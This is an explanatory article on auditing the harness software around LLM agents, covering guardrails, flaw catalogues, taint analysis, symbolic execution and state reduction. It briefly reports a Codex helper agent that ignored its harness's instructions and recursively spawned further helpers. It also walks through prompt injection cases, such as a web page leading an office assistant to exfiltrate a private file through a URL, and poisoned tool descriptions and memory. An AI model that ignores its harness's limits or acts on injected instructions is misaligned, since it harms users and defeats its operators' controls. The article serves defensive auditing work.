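# Auditing the software around the model in LLM agents

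## What surrounds the model and what an audit of it examines

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent adds ordinary software that acts on the model's output by opening files, running commands, querying databases or sending messages, then passes the results back to the model for the next step. This software is usually called the harness, or scaffold. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI work this way, as do agents that companies build with frameworks such as LangChain. An audit of the harness looks for ways that the software and its configuration could do damage, such as leaking a password or sending a message that nobody approved.

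*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists what a harness typically contains: tools, programming interfaces, sandboxes (sealed-off places to run code), memory, validators, permission boundaries, execution loops and feedback channels. It distinguishes these from the model's own abilities and from code that the agent writes for itself during a task, such as a test or a temporary tool. Such code is awkward to audit because the harness may run it even though it appears in no repository that anyone reviewed. It is simplest to count this code as part of the environment state, and the machinery that runs it as part of the harness. Environment state means everything outside the model that a tool can read or change, such as files, databases, memory stores, sessions and remote services.

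### One turn of the agent loop

Suppose an office assistant runs on a company's server and has three tools. `read_file` takes a path and returns the contents of a file in the user's workspace folder. `fetch_url` takes a web address and returns the page. `send_email` takes a recipient, a subject and a body, and sends the email only after the user clicks a button to approve it. The user asks the assistant to look up a new delivery date on a supplier's web page and email it to a colleague, Dana.

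*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent loop. The harness sends the model a context, and the model returns either a final answer or an action. If it returns an action, the harness parses and performs it, then adds the result to the context for the next round. Each stage has its own code and can fail in its own ways.

The harness first assembles the context, which holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the three tools, the user's request and the results of earlier calls. Code determines what goes in, in what order, what to cut when the text grows too long, and how to mark who wrote which part. The model receives all of it as text, which exposes these systems to their best-known weakness, prompt injection, in which the model treats text from outside as an instruction. If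 an earlier result contains an instruction to mail the user's files to a stranger, for example, the model may act on it. Prompt injection is listed as CWE-1427 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses run by the American non-profit MITRE. According to MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, an attacker can often make a model ignore its system prompt with instructions in plain language, or with special characters and tags.

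Tool descriptions, like web pages, can bring outside text into the context. Many agents get some of their tools from an MCP server, a program that offers tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. If `fetch_url` comes from a server run by another firm, that firm writes the tool's description, which enters the context before the user types anything. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a code scanner with rules for this case. One rule checks for hostile instructions in tool descriptions, and another checks for "shadowing", where two servers offer tools with suspiciously similar names.

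Next, the model emits a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as `fetch_url` with the supplier's address. Code has little control over this stage. It sets the available tools, the call format and the model's sampling settings, but the same context can still produce a different call on another run.

The harness then parses the model's text into a function name and arguments. Someone must have specified what happens when the call is incomplete, names a tool that does not exist or gives a list of recipients where the code expects one. If the parser repairs bad calls, the harness may run a call the model never made, while dropping them without an error can leave everyone believing that an email was sent when it wasn't. Silent failures like these, in which the user gets a plausible but wrong result and no exception, are common in the reports that Chen and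 colleagues read.

Guardrails are the checks in the harness that can block or alter an action. Each of the three tools needs a different guardrail.

- For `read_file`, the code must confirm that the path stays inside the workspace. If it only compares the start of the path with the name of the workspace folder, a path that begins correctly and then climbs out with two dots and a slash will pass. This is path traversal, CWE-22.
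- For `fetch_url`, the danger is an address inside the company's own network, which an outsider cannot reach but the server can. Fetching it on an outsider's behalf is server-side request forgery, CWE-918.
- For `send_email`, the approval window must show every recipient and the whole body, and the harness must send exactly the message that the user saw. If some other route through the code reaches the mail function and skips the window, the flaw is missing authorization, CWE-862.

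Once a call passes, the harness executes it with the privileges of its own process. If that process can open every employee's folder, a traversal flaw in `read_file` exposes all of them. MITRE lists "excessive agency" as another name for unnecessary privileges (CWE-250). Some tools are dangerous even with modest privileges. Zhang and colleagues describe a pattern from production agents in which a calculator tool passes its input to Python's `eval` function. `eval` runs any Python expression it receives, so anyone who can influence that input can run code.

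Finally, the harness adds the output to the context. Its code determines how much of the output to keep, whether errors appear as errors, and whether anything goes into long-term memory. The context now includes the text of the supplier's page, so whoever controls that page can influence the model's next turn. If the harness also saves a summary to memory, the page can influence a conversation next week.

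### The environment as a transition

A little notation makes it easier to say what an audit claims. Write the effect of one tool call as

(s′, o) = T(s, c)

where s is the environment state before the call, c is the tool call, s′ is the state afterwards and o is the output that goes back to the model. T stands for everything the harness and the tools do with the call, guardrails included. A successful `read_file` leaves the state as it was, so s′ = s, and o is the text of the file. An approved `send_email` gives an s′ with one more message in Dana's mailbox. When a guardrail blocks a call, s′ = s again and o is a refusal.

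`fetch_url` can send data out, although it seems only to read, like `read_file`. Each request goes to a machine that belongs to somebody else, which can log the requested address. If an attacker persuades the model to request a page on the attacker's site with the contents of a private file appended to the address, the attacker receives the file. In the notation, s′ now includes a copy of the file on the attacker's server. The assistant's designers required human approval for `send_email` because it sends data out, but `fetch_url` needs no approval even though it does the same.

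T is a function only if s includes everything that affects the result, including the current text of the supplier's page and the user's answer in the approval window. An auditor who records only the local files will see the same call on the same files give different results.

Over a whole task, the model produces a sequence of calls c₁, c₂, c₃, …, each acting on the state that the last one left. The code fixes T but not the calls. Chen and colleagues contrast traditional software, whose control flow is set in advance, with agents, whose control flow emerges as the harness and the model interact. The auditor therefore assumes that the model may emit any call the parser accepts, in any order. A safety property then has to hold for every sequence of calls. For the assistant, one such property is that `send_email` never delivers a message unless the user approved those recipients and that text.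 A path is a particular sequence of steps through the harness, its tools and its environment. The number of paths grows so quickly with length (path explosion) that nobody can check them all.

This assumption is deliberately pessimistic. A real model may never emit the one call that gets past the path check. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, object to audits that only read code because they cannot show whether the model's planning would ever reach the weak tool, or whether a guardrail would stop the call at runtime. A flaw found only by reading code is therefore a suspected one, and it becomes a validated finding when someone triggers it in a running agent. But dismissing a flaw for lack of a demonstration would be rash, because even if today's model never reaches it, it will still be in the code when the company switches to another model.

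### Model failures and harness failures

The established way to test a language model for safety is to send it hostile prompts and score the replies. Lv and colleagues argue that tools of this type, such as HarmBench, garak and PyRIT, are insufficient for agents because harm depends on what the surrounding code does with a reply. A reply that looks harmless can trigger an unsafe operation, and guardrails can block a harmful reply before it has any effect.

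Both cases are easy to produce with the office assistant. Suppose the model asks to read a file called `supplier-notes.txt` in the workspace. Nobody scoring the text would object, but the file is a symbolic link (a pointer to another file) to the server's password store, and the harness follows it and returns the passwords. Now suppose an injected instruction leads the model to address the customer list to a stranger. A scorer would count that as a breach, but the approval window shows the stranger's address, the user declines, and s′ = s. The text test has missed the leak and recorded one that did not occur. It still measures how often the guardrails have to work, which is useful because a user who sees an approval window fifty times a day will not read it carefully every time.

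An audit of the harness therefore depends on distinguishing model failures from harness failures. A model failure is a tool call that the task and the developer's instructions did not warrant. A harness failure is code that carries out, alters or misreports a call against a rule that the harness was supposed to enforce. An auditor can tell them apart by holding the call fixed and asking whether the code should have handled it differently. The customer list was a model failure that the harness contained. The symbolic link was a harness failure, and no improvement in the model would remove it. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, similarly defines the vulnerability as whatever lets damaging actions follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, regardless of why the model erred.

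Some failures appear only when the model behaves in a particular way and the harness handles that behaviour badly. Chen and colleagues call these "agent-reactive"; they made up 8.4% of the actively discussed issues in four popular agent projects. In one Codex case, a model acting as coordinator started a helper agent. The harness copied the coordinator's conversation to the helper and added a note telling it to treat the next message as its own task. The helper ignored the note, behaved as a second coordinator and started helpers of its own, which did the same. One can fault the model for ignoring the note, or the harness for relying on a note when a hard limit on nesting would have ended the recursion whatever the model produced. Chen and colleagues found that users in such disputes often ask for a guardrail, while developers may blame the model. Holding the call fixed settles which is at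 fault only where a rule already exists; if nobody specified how deep helpers may nest, the dispute is about what the rule should have been.

Prompt injection also involves both the harness and the model. MITRE defines it as a weakness in how a product constructs its prompts, which makes it a flaw of the harness, though it takes effect through the model. Its output counterpart in MITRE's catalogue, CWE-1426, covers products that fail to check what a generative model produces against their security policy. Auditors do better to assume that injection will sometimes succeed and to concentrate on the output side, where code can enforce a rule. In the announcement of the latest edition of OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications (OWASP, 2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, similarly recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled and putting enforceable controls around what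 it can access and do.

### Terms for tracing flaws and scoring tools

Much of the work on agent code traces where outside text can go. A source is a place where untrusted data enters, and a sink is an operation that does harm if such data controls it. Taint analysis marks data from a source as tainted and tracks whether it can reach a sink. In the scanner of Zhang and colleagues, the sources include function parameters and the text that a model returns. The sinks include `eval` and calls that start another program or run a database query. In the office assistant, the supplier's page is a source. The sinks include the recipient field of `send_email`, the path given to `read_file`, and the address given to `fetch_url`.

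Taint analysis is harder here than in ordinary software because no line of code copies text from the supplier's page into the recipient field. The text can influence that field only through the model, where the analysis cannot follow it. The usual remedy is to treat everything the model emits as tainted, which Zhang and colleagues point out that the general-purpose scanners Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL do not do. This remedy also taints the delivery date in the email to Dana, even though the purpose of the task was to pass on that date. Taint shows that outsiders can influence a value, but the rule that the harness enforces has to specify whether they should be able to.

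A tool's precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real, and its recall is the share of real flaws that it reports. Zhang and colleagues tested their scanner on 22 samples of agent code and configuration in which experts had marked 42 flaws. It made 46 reports, of which 40 were correct, so its precision was 40/46, or 87%, and its recall was 40/42, or 95%. Semgrep made 10 reports, all correct, so its precision was 100% and its recall was 24%. The same team built the scanner and the test set, which is a reason to expect lower figures elsewhere. Nobody knows how many flaws a deployed agent has, so nobody can compute a tool's recall on it.

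An analysis is sound if it finds every violation of the stated property, within its stated assumptions. Soundness means perfect recall for that property but does not guarantee precision. For example, a checker that rejects every program containing `send_email` is sound with respect to unapproved mail, but useless. The scanner of Zhang and colleagues is not sound because it follows tainted data only within a single function. If `read_file` passes its path to a helper function that opens the file, the scanner misses the flow.

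### Catalogues of flaws

Auditors classify their findings with public catalogues so that different teams and tools can compare results. The broadest is CWE, whose version 5.0, dated 28 October 2026 in MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), lists 956 software and hardware weaknesses. A much shorter selection, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, had 17 entries in its April 2026 version. Four are specific to AI, including the two for prompt injection and unchecked model output. The other thirteen, such as path traversal and server-side request forgery, are familiar from all kinds of software. MITRE adds that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities stem from such common weaknesses. This is encouraging for someone auditing a harness, because methods for finding these weaknesses have existed for decades.

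The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications starts from risks to agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, set out its ten categories, with codes from ASI01 to ASI10:

- ASI01, agent goal hijack
- ASI02, tool misuse
- ASI03, identity and privilege abuse
- ASI04, supply chain vulnerabilities, such as a compromised MCP server
- ASI05, unexpected code execution
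- ASI06, memory and context poisoning
- ASI07, insecure communication between agents
- ASI08, cascading failures
- ASI09, exploitation of the trust that people place in agents
- ASI10, rogue agents

CWE numbers classify flaws in code, while OWASP categories describe what may result from a flaw or how an attacker exploits it. The weak path check in `read_file` is CWE-22 wherever it occurs, but it might fall under OWASP's category for tool misuse or the one for privilege abuse, depending on what the attacker does with it. The rogue agents category largely concerns the model's own behaviour, and a harness's source code reveals little about that. Zhang and colleagues report that their rules cover all ten OWASP categories, but a rule can catch one narrow pattern in a category and miss the rest.

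The August 2026 edition of OWASP's older list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, ranks prompt injection first for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that few recorded incidents support that ranking. Excessive agency ranks third. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Such rankings help an auditor decide where to look first, but they are not evidence about any particular product.

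### What an auditor can collect

How much evidence an auditor can gather depends on access. Lv and colleagues assume the auditor is an insider, such as a maintainer or a company's own security engineer, who has the source code, configuration, prompts, tool definitions and permission settings, and can run the agent in a test environment and watch its tool calls, logs and state changes. A customer who buys the finished product may have only the product and whatever flaws others have published.

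The weak path check in `read_file` illustrates what each kind of evidence can show. Someone reading the source can see within minutes that the code compares only the start of the path, and can report a suspected flaw without knowing whether the model would ever send a path that exploits it. An attempt to prove formally that no call reads outside the workspace will fail, and may produce the offending path as a counterexample. After a repair, the proof would cover every possible call, provided its assumptions about the file system hold. A tester runs the agent, plants an instruction in a web page and checks whether the contents of an outside file come back. If they do, the test proves the flaw exists; otherwise, the tester has learned only about one model and a handful of prompts. Comparing records of the environment before and after the attack doesn't reveal this flaw, because reading a file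 leaves the environment unchanged (s′ = s), so the auditor also needs a log of the outputs. For `send_email`, the same comparison would be decisive. The last kind of evidence is the reports that users and security researchers file against shipped agents. These show that pre-release checks missed a flaw, but they over-represent visible failures, and a file's owner sees no sign that the assistant read it without permission.

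## Why every path cannot be checked

The office assistant's harness must never deliver an email the user has not approved, whatever calls the model makes. Running the assistant a thousand times and watching the outbox would test that rule on at most a thousand paths. Symbolic execution covers far more, because it runs the code on placeholders that stand for all possible inputs at once. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) traces the technique to the 1970s, when researchers wanted a middle ground between formal proof and tests with hand-picked inputs.

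### Symbolic execution of a dispatch function

Suppose the harness passes each parsed tool call to the function below. The value `approved` records whether the user clicked the button.

```python
def dispatch(name, path, to, approved):
    if name == "read_file":
        if path.startswith("/workspace/"):
            return read(path)
        return "refused"
    if name == "send_email":
        if len(to) > 1:
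            if not approved:
                return "refused"
        return send(to)
    return "unknown tool"
```

An ordinary test supplies concrete values and follows one route through the function. A symbolic execution engine starts with four unknowns instead. At the first `if`, the name could be `read_file` or something else, so the engine forks into two copies, one for each case. Each copy forks again at every later branch that depends on an unknown, and keeps a list of the assumptions it has made so far. This list is the path condition. `dispatch` has six paths:

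| Path | Path condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_file`; path begins with `/workspace/` | reads the file |
| 2 | `read_file`; path begins otherwise | refuses |
| 3 | `send_email`; several recipients; not approved | refuses |
| 4 | `send_email`; several recipients; approved | sends |
| 5 | `send_email`; at most one recipient | sends |
| 6 | any other name | reports an unknown tool |

The engine passes each condition to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Most engines use an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, such as Z3, which handles formulas over numbers, arrays and other data types. If no values satisfy the condition, the path can never occur. Otherwise, the solver returns a set of values that does, which can be used as a test input.

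To check the approval rule, the auditor adds "not approved" to the condition of each path that ends in `send`. Path 4 then requires the message to be both approved and not approved, which is impossible. But the solver can satisfy path 5 with a single address and no approval click, so the function asks for approval before group mailings but not before mail to one person.

The path traversal flaw is hidden in Path 1. If the auditor gives the solver a formula for resolving `..` in a file path, the solver can return `/workspace/../etc/passwd`. It won't find a symbolic link that leads out of the workspace, because the link is on the disk, not in the code.

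According to Bailey and Nicholas, James King, one of the technique's originators, found that the theorem provers of his day could not handle even modest programming languages. SMT solvers later made the technique practical. The best-known engine, KLEE, dates from 2008 and analyses C and C++ programs.

### How fast the paths multiply

`dispatch` has five conditions but only six paths, because an execution reaches most of them only if earlier ones went a certain way. Independent conditions produce many more paths. Suppose the harness checks a tool call for optional fields, such as a timeout, a copy line and an attachment, and handles each one separately. Each check doubles the number of paths, so n checks give 2ⁿ. Ten checks give 1,024 paths, and thirty give more than a billion.

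Loops remove the upper limit on the number of paths. Suppose the harness goes through a list of recipients and treats addresses inside and outside the company differently. A list of k recipients gives 2ᵏ paths, and k can be any number. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* that KLEE treats each further pass through a loop as a new path, even though the code is the same, because each pass adds constraints to the path's history. If the harness rejects lists of more than twenty addresses, the number of paths is finite. The engine can impose its own limit instead, but it will then miss any flaw that needs a longer list.

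The agent loop is a loop of this kind, and its body contains the whole harness and all its tools. With three tools, ten calls can follow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, which a computer simulating a thousand runs a second would finish in about a minute. But a path also depends on each call's arguments and results. `read_file` might find the file, find nothing, or find a file too large to return, and the harness may handle each case differently. If each tool has ten distinct combinations of arguments and results, every call has thirty possibilities. Ten calls then give 30¹⁰, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ paths, and the same computer would need about 18,700 years. A million such computers would take a week, but they would need almost seventeen years if the task grew to twelve calls. A real model would also answer too slowly for a thousand runs a second.

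The figure of ten cases per call is only an illustration, but the total depends heavily on it. With two cases per call, the total falls to about 60 million, which would take seventeen hours to check. Whether an audit finishes can therefore depend on how finely it distinguishes between cases.

Calls may also overlap. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) describes agents that make many model calls in parallel, the number of which can vary significantly even for identical user requests. If two helper agents each make ten calls on the same files, the calls can interleave in 184,756 ways, even if every argument is fixed.

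Some tasks take more than ten calls. An agent loop can run forever unless it has an effective bound, such as a maximum number of turns, a timeout or a budget (*When Agents Do Not Stop*, 2026). Even with a limit of fifty turns, thirty possibilities per turn give about 7 × 10⁷³ paths, which is too many to check one by one.

### What the solver cannot see

Engineers get useful results from symbolic execution on ordinary programs, even though those have branches and loops too. But agents also contain steps the solver has no formula for.

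The most obvious obstacle is the model. When code doubles a number x and then tests whether the result is 12, the solver receives the formula x × 2 = 12 and returns 6. There is no formula a solver could use to connect the text of a supplier's web page to the next tool call. In principle one could write out the model's arithmetic, but it would have billions of terms, and solvers fail on far less. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (Bouras and Mechtaev, 2026) gives an example from a mathematical library in which a branch depends on a sine and a cosine. Even a version of KLEE designed for such arithmetic could not solve it.

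External services cause a different problem because the engine cannot run them on placeholders. A path through the office assistant continues into the mail server, the supplier's website and the disk, so somebody has to write a substitute for each. Bailey and Nicholas warn that an inaccurate substitute can introduce false assumptions or hide important paths. If the substitute for `fetch_url` always returns a complete page, the analysis will miss a crash caused by a truncated one. If it can return any text, it won't hide any flaws, but the analysis may report some that no real website could trigger.

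The assistant's memory also carries over between sessions, whereas an analysis usually starts the program in a known state and stops when the program ends. Following two sessions of ten calls each would mean checking 30²⁰ paths, about 3.5 × 10²⁹. The alternative is to analyse one session and assume that the memory at its start could contain anything. This covers every possible history, but it also includes memories that no history could have produced.

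### The model as an unconstrained chooser

The standard remedy is for the auditor to assume pessimistically that the model may emit any well-formed tool call at any turn. The symbolic run of `dispatch` already used this assumption, since the engine treated the values that come from the model (the tool's name, the path and the recipients) as unknowns.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses the same idea in a proof. It extends a programming language with an operation for calling an agent, and represents the LLM as an arbitrary function that receives a prompt and returns a program. The returned program may call further agents, up to a fixed depth. The proof uses induction on that depth to show that a property of the program's trace (the record of its actions) holds whatever the function returns. AgentVerify, a system covered in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues,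 2026), puts the model inside a finite-state machine and lets it choose freely among the available moves.

This approach is sound for safety properties, which require that something never happens. Let A be the set of all call sequences that the harness accepts, and R the set that a real model could produce. Every sequence in R is also in A, so if no sequence in A delivers an unapproved email, none in R does. The argument holds for any prompt and any model, provided A is complete. For example, if the parser repairs malformed calls, A must include the repaired calls.

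If we assume the model may do anything, we cannot show that the assistant will get something done. The model might read the same file forever, so a request might never get an answer. Even if some sequence in A completes the task, the real model may never produce it.

The drawback is that A contains sequences no real model would produce, such as nine readings of the same file followed by an email to a thousand copies of Dana's address. An auditor may have to sort through many reports of such sequences. Prompt injection is a reason not to discard them too quickly, because an attacker who controls the supplier's page will look for a strange call that gets through. It helps to ask whether anyone who can put text into the context would gain from the sequence.

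A developer can also make A smaller. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that every major agent framework lets the model decide what to do next and when to stop. In their design, ordinary code controls all looping, branching and sequencing, and calls the model only for steps that need reasoning or text. Their concerns are cost and reliability, but the design would also help an auditor. If code fixed the order of the assistant's ten calls, 10¹⁰ combinations of arguments and results would remain, and the same computer could check them in about four months instead of 18,700 years. But the assistant could then handle only tasks whose structure a programmer had foreseen.

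### What undecidability rules out

Methods that reason about a program as a whole, without following its paths, also have limits. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning one that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies the theorem to properties of agents, such as accessing only approved programming interfaces or staying within a refund limit.

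*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which can be adapted to email. For any program M and input w, suppose a tool runs M on w and sends an unapproved email if M finishes. The tool breaks the approval rule if and only if M finishes. A perfect checker for the rule could therefore determine, for every program and input, whether the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem itself covers only the function that a program computes, and sending an email is a side effect. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends a related theorem to observable behaviour, which includes sending email.

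A search through longer and longer runs will eventually find an unapproved email if the program can send one, because the email would be sent after a finite number of steps. If the program can't send one, the search never ends, so it never confirms that the program is safe.

The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular harness is safe, because it concerns a checker that must work for every program. It also allows general tools that make some errors, such as a sound checker that rejects some safe programs or a set of tests that passes some unsafe ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) finds that the safety of agents is undecidable in general but becomes decidable when context, values and running time have limits. The bounded problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. For a harness with a turn limit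 on a finite machine, the obstacle is therefore the size of the search, as in the arithmetic above.

Rice's theorem matters most when the agent writes code. *Pandora's Toolbox* defines an agent as a language model that produces programs for a computer to run and then receives the results. If the office assistant had a tool for running any Python script, the model could submit arbitrary programs, and no advance check could correctly classify all of them as safe or unsafe. The harness could still confine a script or monitor it as it runs.

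*No finite rulebook* also cites a result by Ray on guardrails that inspect each tool call before it runs. Such a guardrail can enforce a safety policy if the calls so far are enough to establish that nothing forbidden has happened yet. The approval rule meets this condition because checking it requires only the message and the record of the click, but a rule against emails that Dana will regret next month does not, because her regret would come after the email was sent.

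*Pandora's Toolbox* also finds that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together, so auditing each agent separately is not enough. For example, one agent might be able to read private files but not send them, while another can send email but not open private files. If the two share a folder, the first can copy a private file into it and the second can email that file outside the company.

### How far current tools reach

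Recent work uses language models to guide symbolic execution. KLEECopilot, a tool by Chen, Xiao and colleagues, has an LLM read the source code and mark lines that look vulnerable. KLEE then prioritises paths that lead towards the marked lines and exits loops that contain none. In ten-hour runs on twelve real C and C++ programs, the tool covered 125.82% more lines than EMPC, a recent method for choosing paths.

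The gain in flaws found was smaller. KLEECopilot found 87 distinct violations on the eleven programs suitable for this test, against 70 for EMPC and 81 for KLEE's own strategy of picking paths at random. Developers confirmed 12 of the 87 as security issues. Chen, Xiao and colleagues class the other 75 as undefined behaviour, such as integer overflows, which may or may not do harm. The choice of LLM also mattered. The tool found 60 violations with no marks and only 54 with marks from one of the Qwen models.

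Bouras and Mechtaev work on the solver's limits instead. Their tool, Gordian, uses an LLM to write short helper code for the fragments the solver cannot handle. In the example with the sine and cosine, the program takes a branch only if sin x × cos x is negative, and earlier code requires x to have an absolute value of at least 2. Gordian first replaces the sine and cosine with two free variables, for which the solver returns 10 and −1. No angle has that sine and cosine, so the helper code looks for the closest match and finds x ≈ 1.67. This is too small, so Gordian moves to the nearest permitted value, 2. The sine of 2 is about 0.909 and the cosine about −0.416, so their product is negative and the program takes the branch. Gordian then runs the original program on this input to confirm the result, so a mistake by the LLM can waste time or hide a path but cannot make Gordian accept an input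 that fails to reach the branch.

Across its benchmarks, Gordian improved coverage by a relative 28.5% to 115.2% over the strongest conventional version of KLEE. On four widely used programs that process structured text, including the JSON processor jq, it reached about 52% of the lines on average, leaving almost half the code unexecuted, while KLEE alone reached 26%. The programs had between about 2,800 and 11,800 lines, and each configuration had 36 hours to run.

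Even full line coverage would leave paths unchecked. Five test inputs can execute every line of `dispatch` by following paths 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and `dispatch` would behave correctly on all five. The flaw is on path 5, where every line is also on at least one other path.

These results also transfer poorly to agents. KLEE works on C and C++, but Gemini-CLI is written in TypeScript and LangChain's main library in Python. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) studies Python, but tests whether LLMs can work out paths without a symbolic engine, an approach that loses the exactness of a solver. Bouras and Mechtaev also expect Gordian to help less with programs that are difficult because their environment is hard to model, and an agent harness is such a program.

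Researchers have tried applying model checking, which explores the states of a simplified model of the system, directly to agents. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in LLM agents. They found none that demonstrated model checking at the scale of realistic long tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems that can take an agent hundreds of actions. Existing verified systems handle between 5 and 30 actions. Some of this work checks a single plan that the language model has already written, which is much easier than checking every plan it might write.

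The review may have missed relevant work, since one person did the original screening and a later check found eleven relevant papers it had left out. The main search ended in May 2026, and the review did not cover commercial systems. Still, each action multiplies the number of paths, so an agent that takes several hundred actions has far more possible paths than one that takes thirty. An audit of a long-running agent has to leave most of them unchecked.

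## How the search is cut down and what is lost

An auditor who leaves out paths may miss a flaw on one of them. A reduction avoids this risk if it is sound, meaning that whenever a path in the full search breaks the property, some path in the smaller search does too. Other cuts are heuristics, based on guesses about where flaws are likely to be. Symbolic execution engines use both kinds. According to Bailey and Nicholas, they merge similar states and also drop "low-value" paths. Merging can be sound, but dropping these paths is a heuristic because nobody can know in advance that a path has low value. If a search finds no violation after a sound reduction, the property holds, but after a heuristic cut the same result covers only the paths that were left.

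### Merging equivalent states

To check that the office assistant sends no unapproved email after reading a private file, an auditor only needs to know whether the assistant has read a private file and whether the user has approved the message about to go out, not the whole history of the session. Two sessions that agree on both facts can be treated as the same for this property, even if one has made three calls and the other three hundred. These two yes/no facts give four states, and with three tools there are 12 combinations of state and tool.

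| Private file read? | Message approved? | `read_file` | `fetch_url` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | first fact may become yes | no change | may send or refuse |
| No | Yes | first fact may become yes | no change | sends and uses up the approval |
| Yes | No | no change | no change | must refuse |
| Yes | Yes | no change | no change | sends and uses up the approval |

The user's click changes the second fact from no to yes, although it is not a tool call. A session starts in the state in the first row, and every call or click leads to one of the same four states. If the code behaves as the table requires in all 12 cases, no sequence of calls, however long, can break the property.

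Only `send_email` in the third row can break the property, and the `dispatch` function from the previous section fails there because it mishandles single recipients. `dispatch` has six paths, so a symbolic engine needs at most 24 path checks to cover the four states. The counterexample has two steps, reading a private file and then emailing one person.

The idea is older than LLM agents. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives a two-state machine for the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The first file read moves the machine to its second state, which has no transition for sending, so the machine rejects any run that then tries to send a message. Adding the approval doubles the number of states to four.

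The table is valid only if the two facts determine how the code responds. Suppose the harness stores an approval as a flag, without a copy of the message. The model could get approval for a harmless note to Dana and then send the customer list. An auditor who defines the second fact as "the user has clicked" would miss this, so the fact has to be that the user approved exactly this message. If the code skips the approval window after three refusals, the state must also include the number of refusals. An auditor who is unsure what the code does can allow both outcomes, which keeps the reduction sound but may produce false alarms.

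Some of the necessary facts are not in the record of calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a language for rules about the sequence of tool calls. In one of its examples, whether an agent may modify an order can depend on information that only the tool holds, so Agent-C also lets rules read the tool's state. In the office assistant, whether a file is private may depend on its disk permissions, which someone can change during a session.

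Every extra yes/no fact doubles the number of states. With three tools, twenty facts give about 3.1 million combinations, which a computer can check, but fifty facts give about 3.4 × 10¹⁵.

An engine can also merge paths within a single call. If the code that handles an optional timeout rejoins the main route, the engine can continue with one state whose condition covers the cases with and without a timeout. Merging after each of thirty such branches leaves one state instead of more than a billion paths, but gives the solver a longer formula.

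### A leak that the property does not cover

Even if all 12 cases pass, the assistant could still leak the private file through the address in a `fetch_url` call, which the table marks "no change" in every row. The property covers only email, so the reduction did not cause this gap.

The auditor could widen the property to forbid any unapproved message or web request after a private file is read. The same four states suffice, but `fetch_url` must now refuse in the third row. The assistant fails this test because it never asks for approval before fetching a page. If this were repaired, a user who asks the assistant to read a private list of suppliers and look up each one would have to approve every page.

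A finer rule would block only the requests that carry information from the file. Schneider explains that a mechanism monitoring a program as it runs cannot enforce exactly that rule, because it observes only the current run, and whether information flows from one value to another depends on what would have happened in other runs. For example, a request for page 7 of a website looks harmless, but it leaks a digit if the model would have requested page 4 had the file contained a 4. According to Schneider, mechanisms said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule, which also forbids some harmless runs.

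### Dropping repeated orders and unrelated code

Partial-order reduction removes paths that differ only in the order of independent steps. Two calls are independent if swapping them leaves the same final state and the same outputs, and neither affects whether the other may run. Their order must also not affect whether the property holds. An assistant can read ten unrelated files in 3,628,800 orders, and the auditor needs to check only one. The order of `read_file` and `send_email` does matter, because the property allows an unapproved email before the private file is read but not after.

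Establishing independence is the hard part. Two fetches from the same website can interfere even though they look independent, because the server may answer the second differently after receiving the first. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in a system that speeds up coding agents by running predicted tool calls early and out of order. The system runs each call in an isolated copy of the environment and traces what the call depends on and changes. It then commits the results in the original order, after checking each against the state left by earlier calls, so a wrong guess about independence only wastes some work. An auditor who drops an order has no such later check, and must therefore establish that the two calls do not interfere in any run the auditor claims to cover, not just in one observed run.

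Slicing starts from a sink and works backwards, keeping only the code and tools that could influence it. To check who can set the recipient of an email, an auditor can ignore the code that draws the assistant's progress bar. Slicing is sound if it follows every route by which data can travel, including indirect ones. For example, one tool may save text to a file that another reads later, although neither calls the other. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) includes such links through files and database records when it traces chains of tools back from dangerous operations. In a hand-checked sample, the extracted chains had a precision of 91.50%, but this figure doesn't measure how many chains were missed.

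### Limits on turns, loops and time

The simplest heuristic is to stop each test early. AgentLens, an auditing tool by Lv and colleagues, limits each test conversation to five turns to save time, though an auditor can raise the limit. A five-turn test will miss an attack that needs more turns, such as one where the attacker plants a note in memory, waits for the assistant to summarise it, and then gets the summary into an email several requests later.

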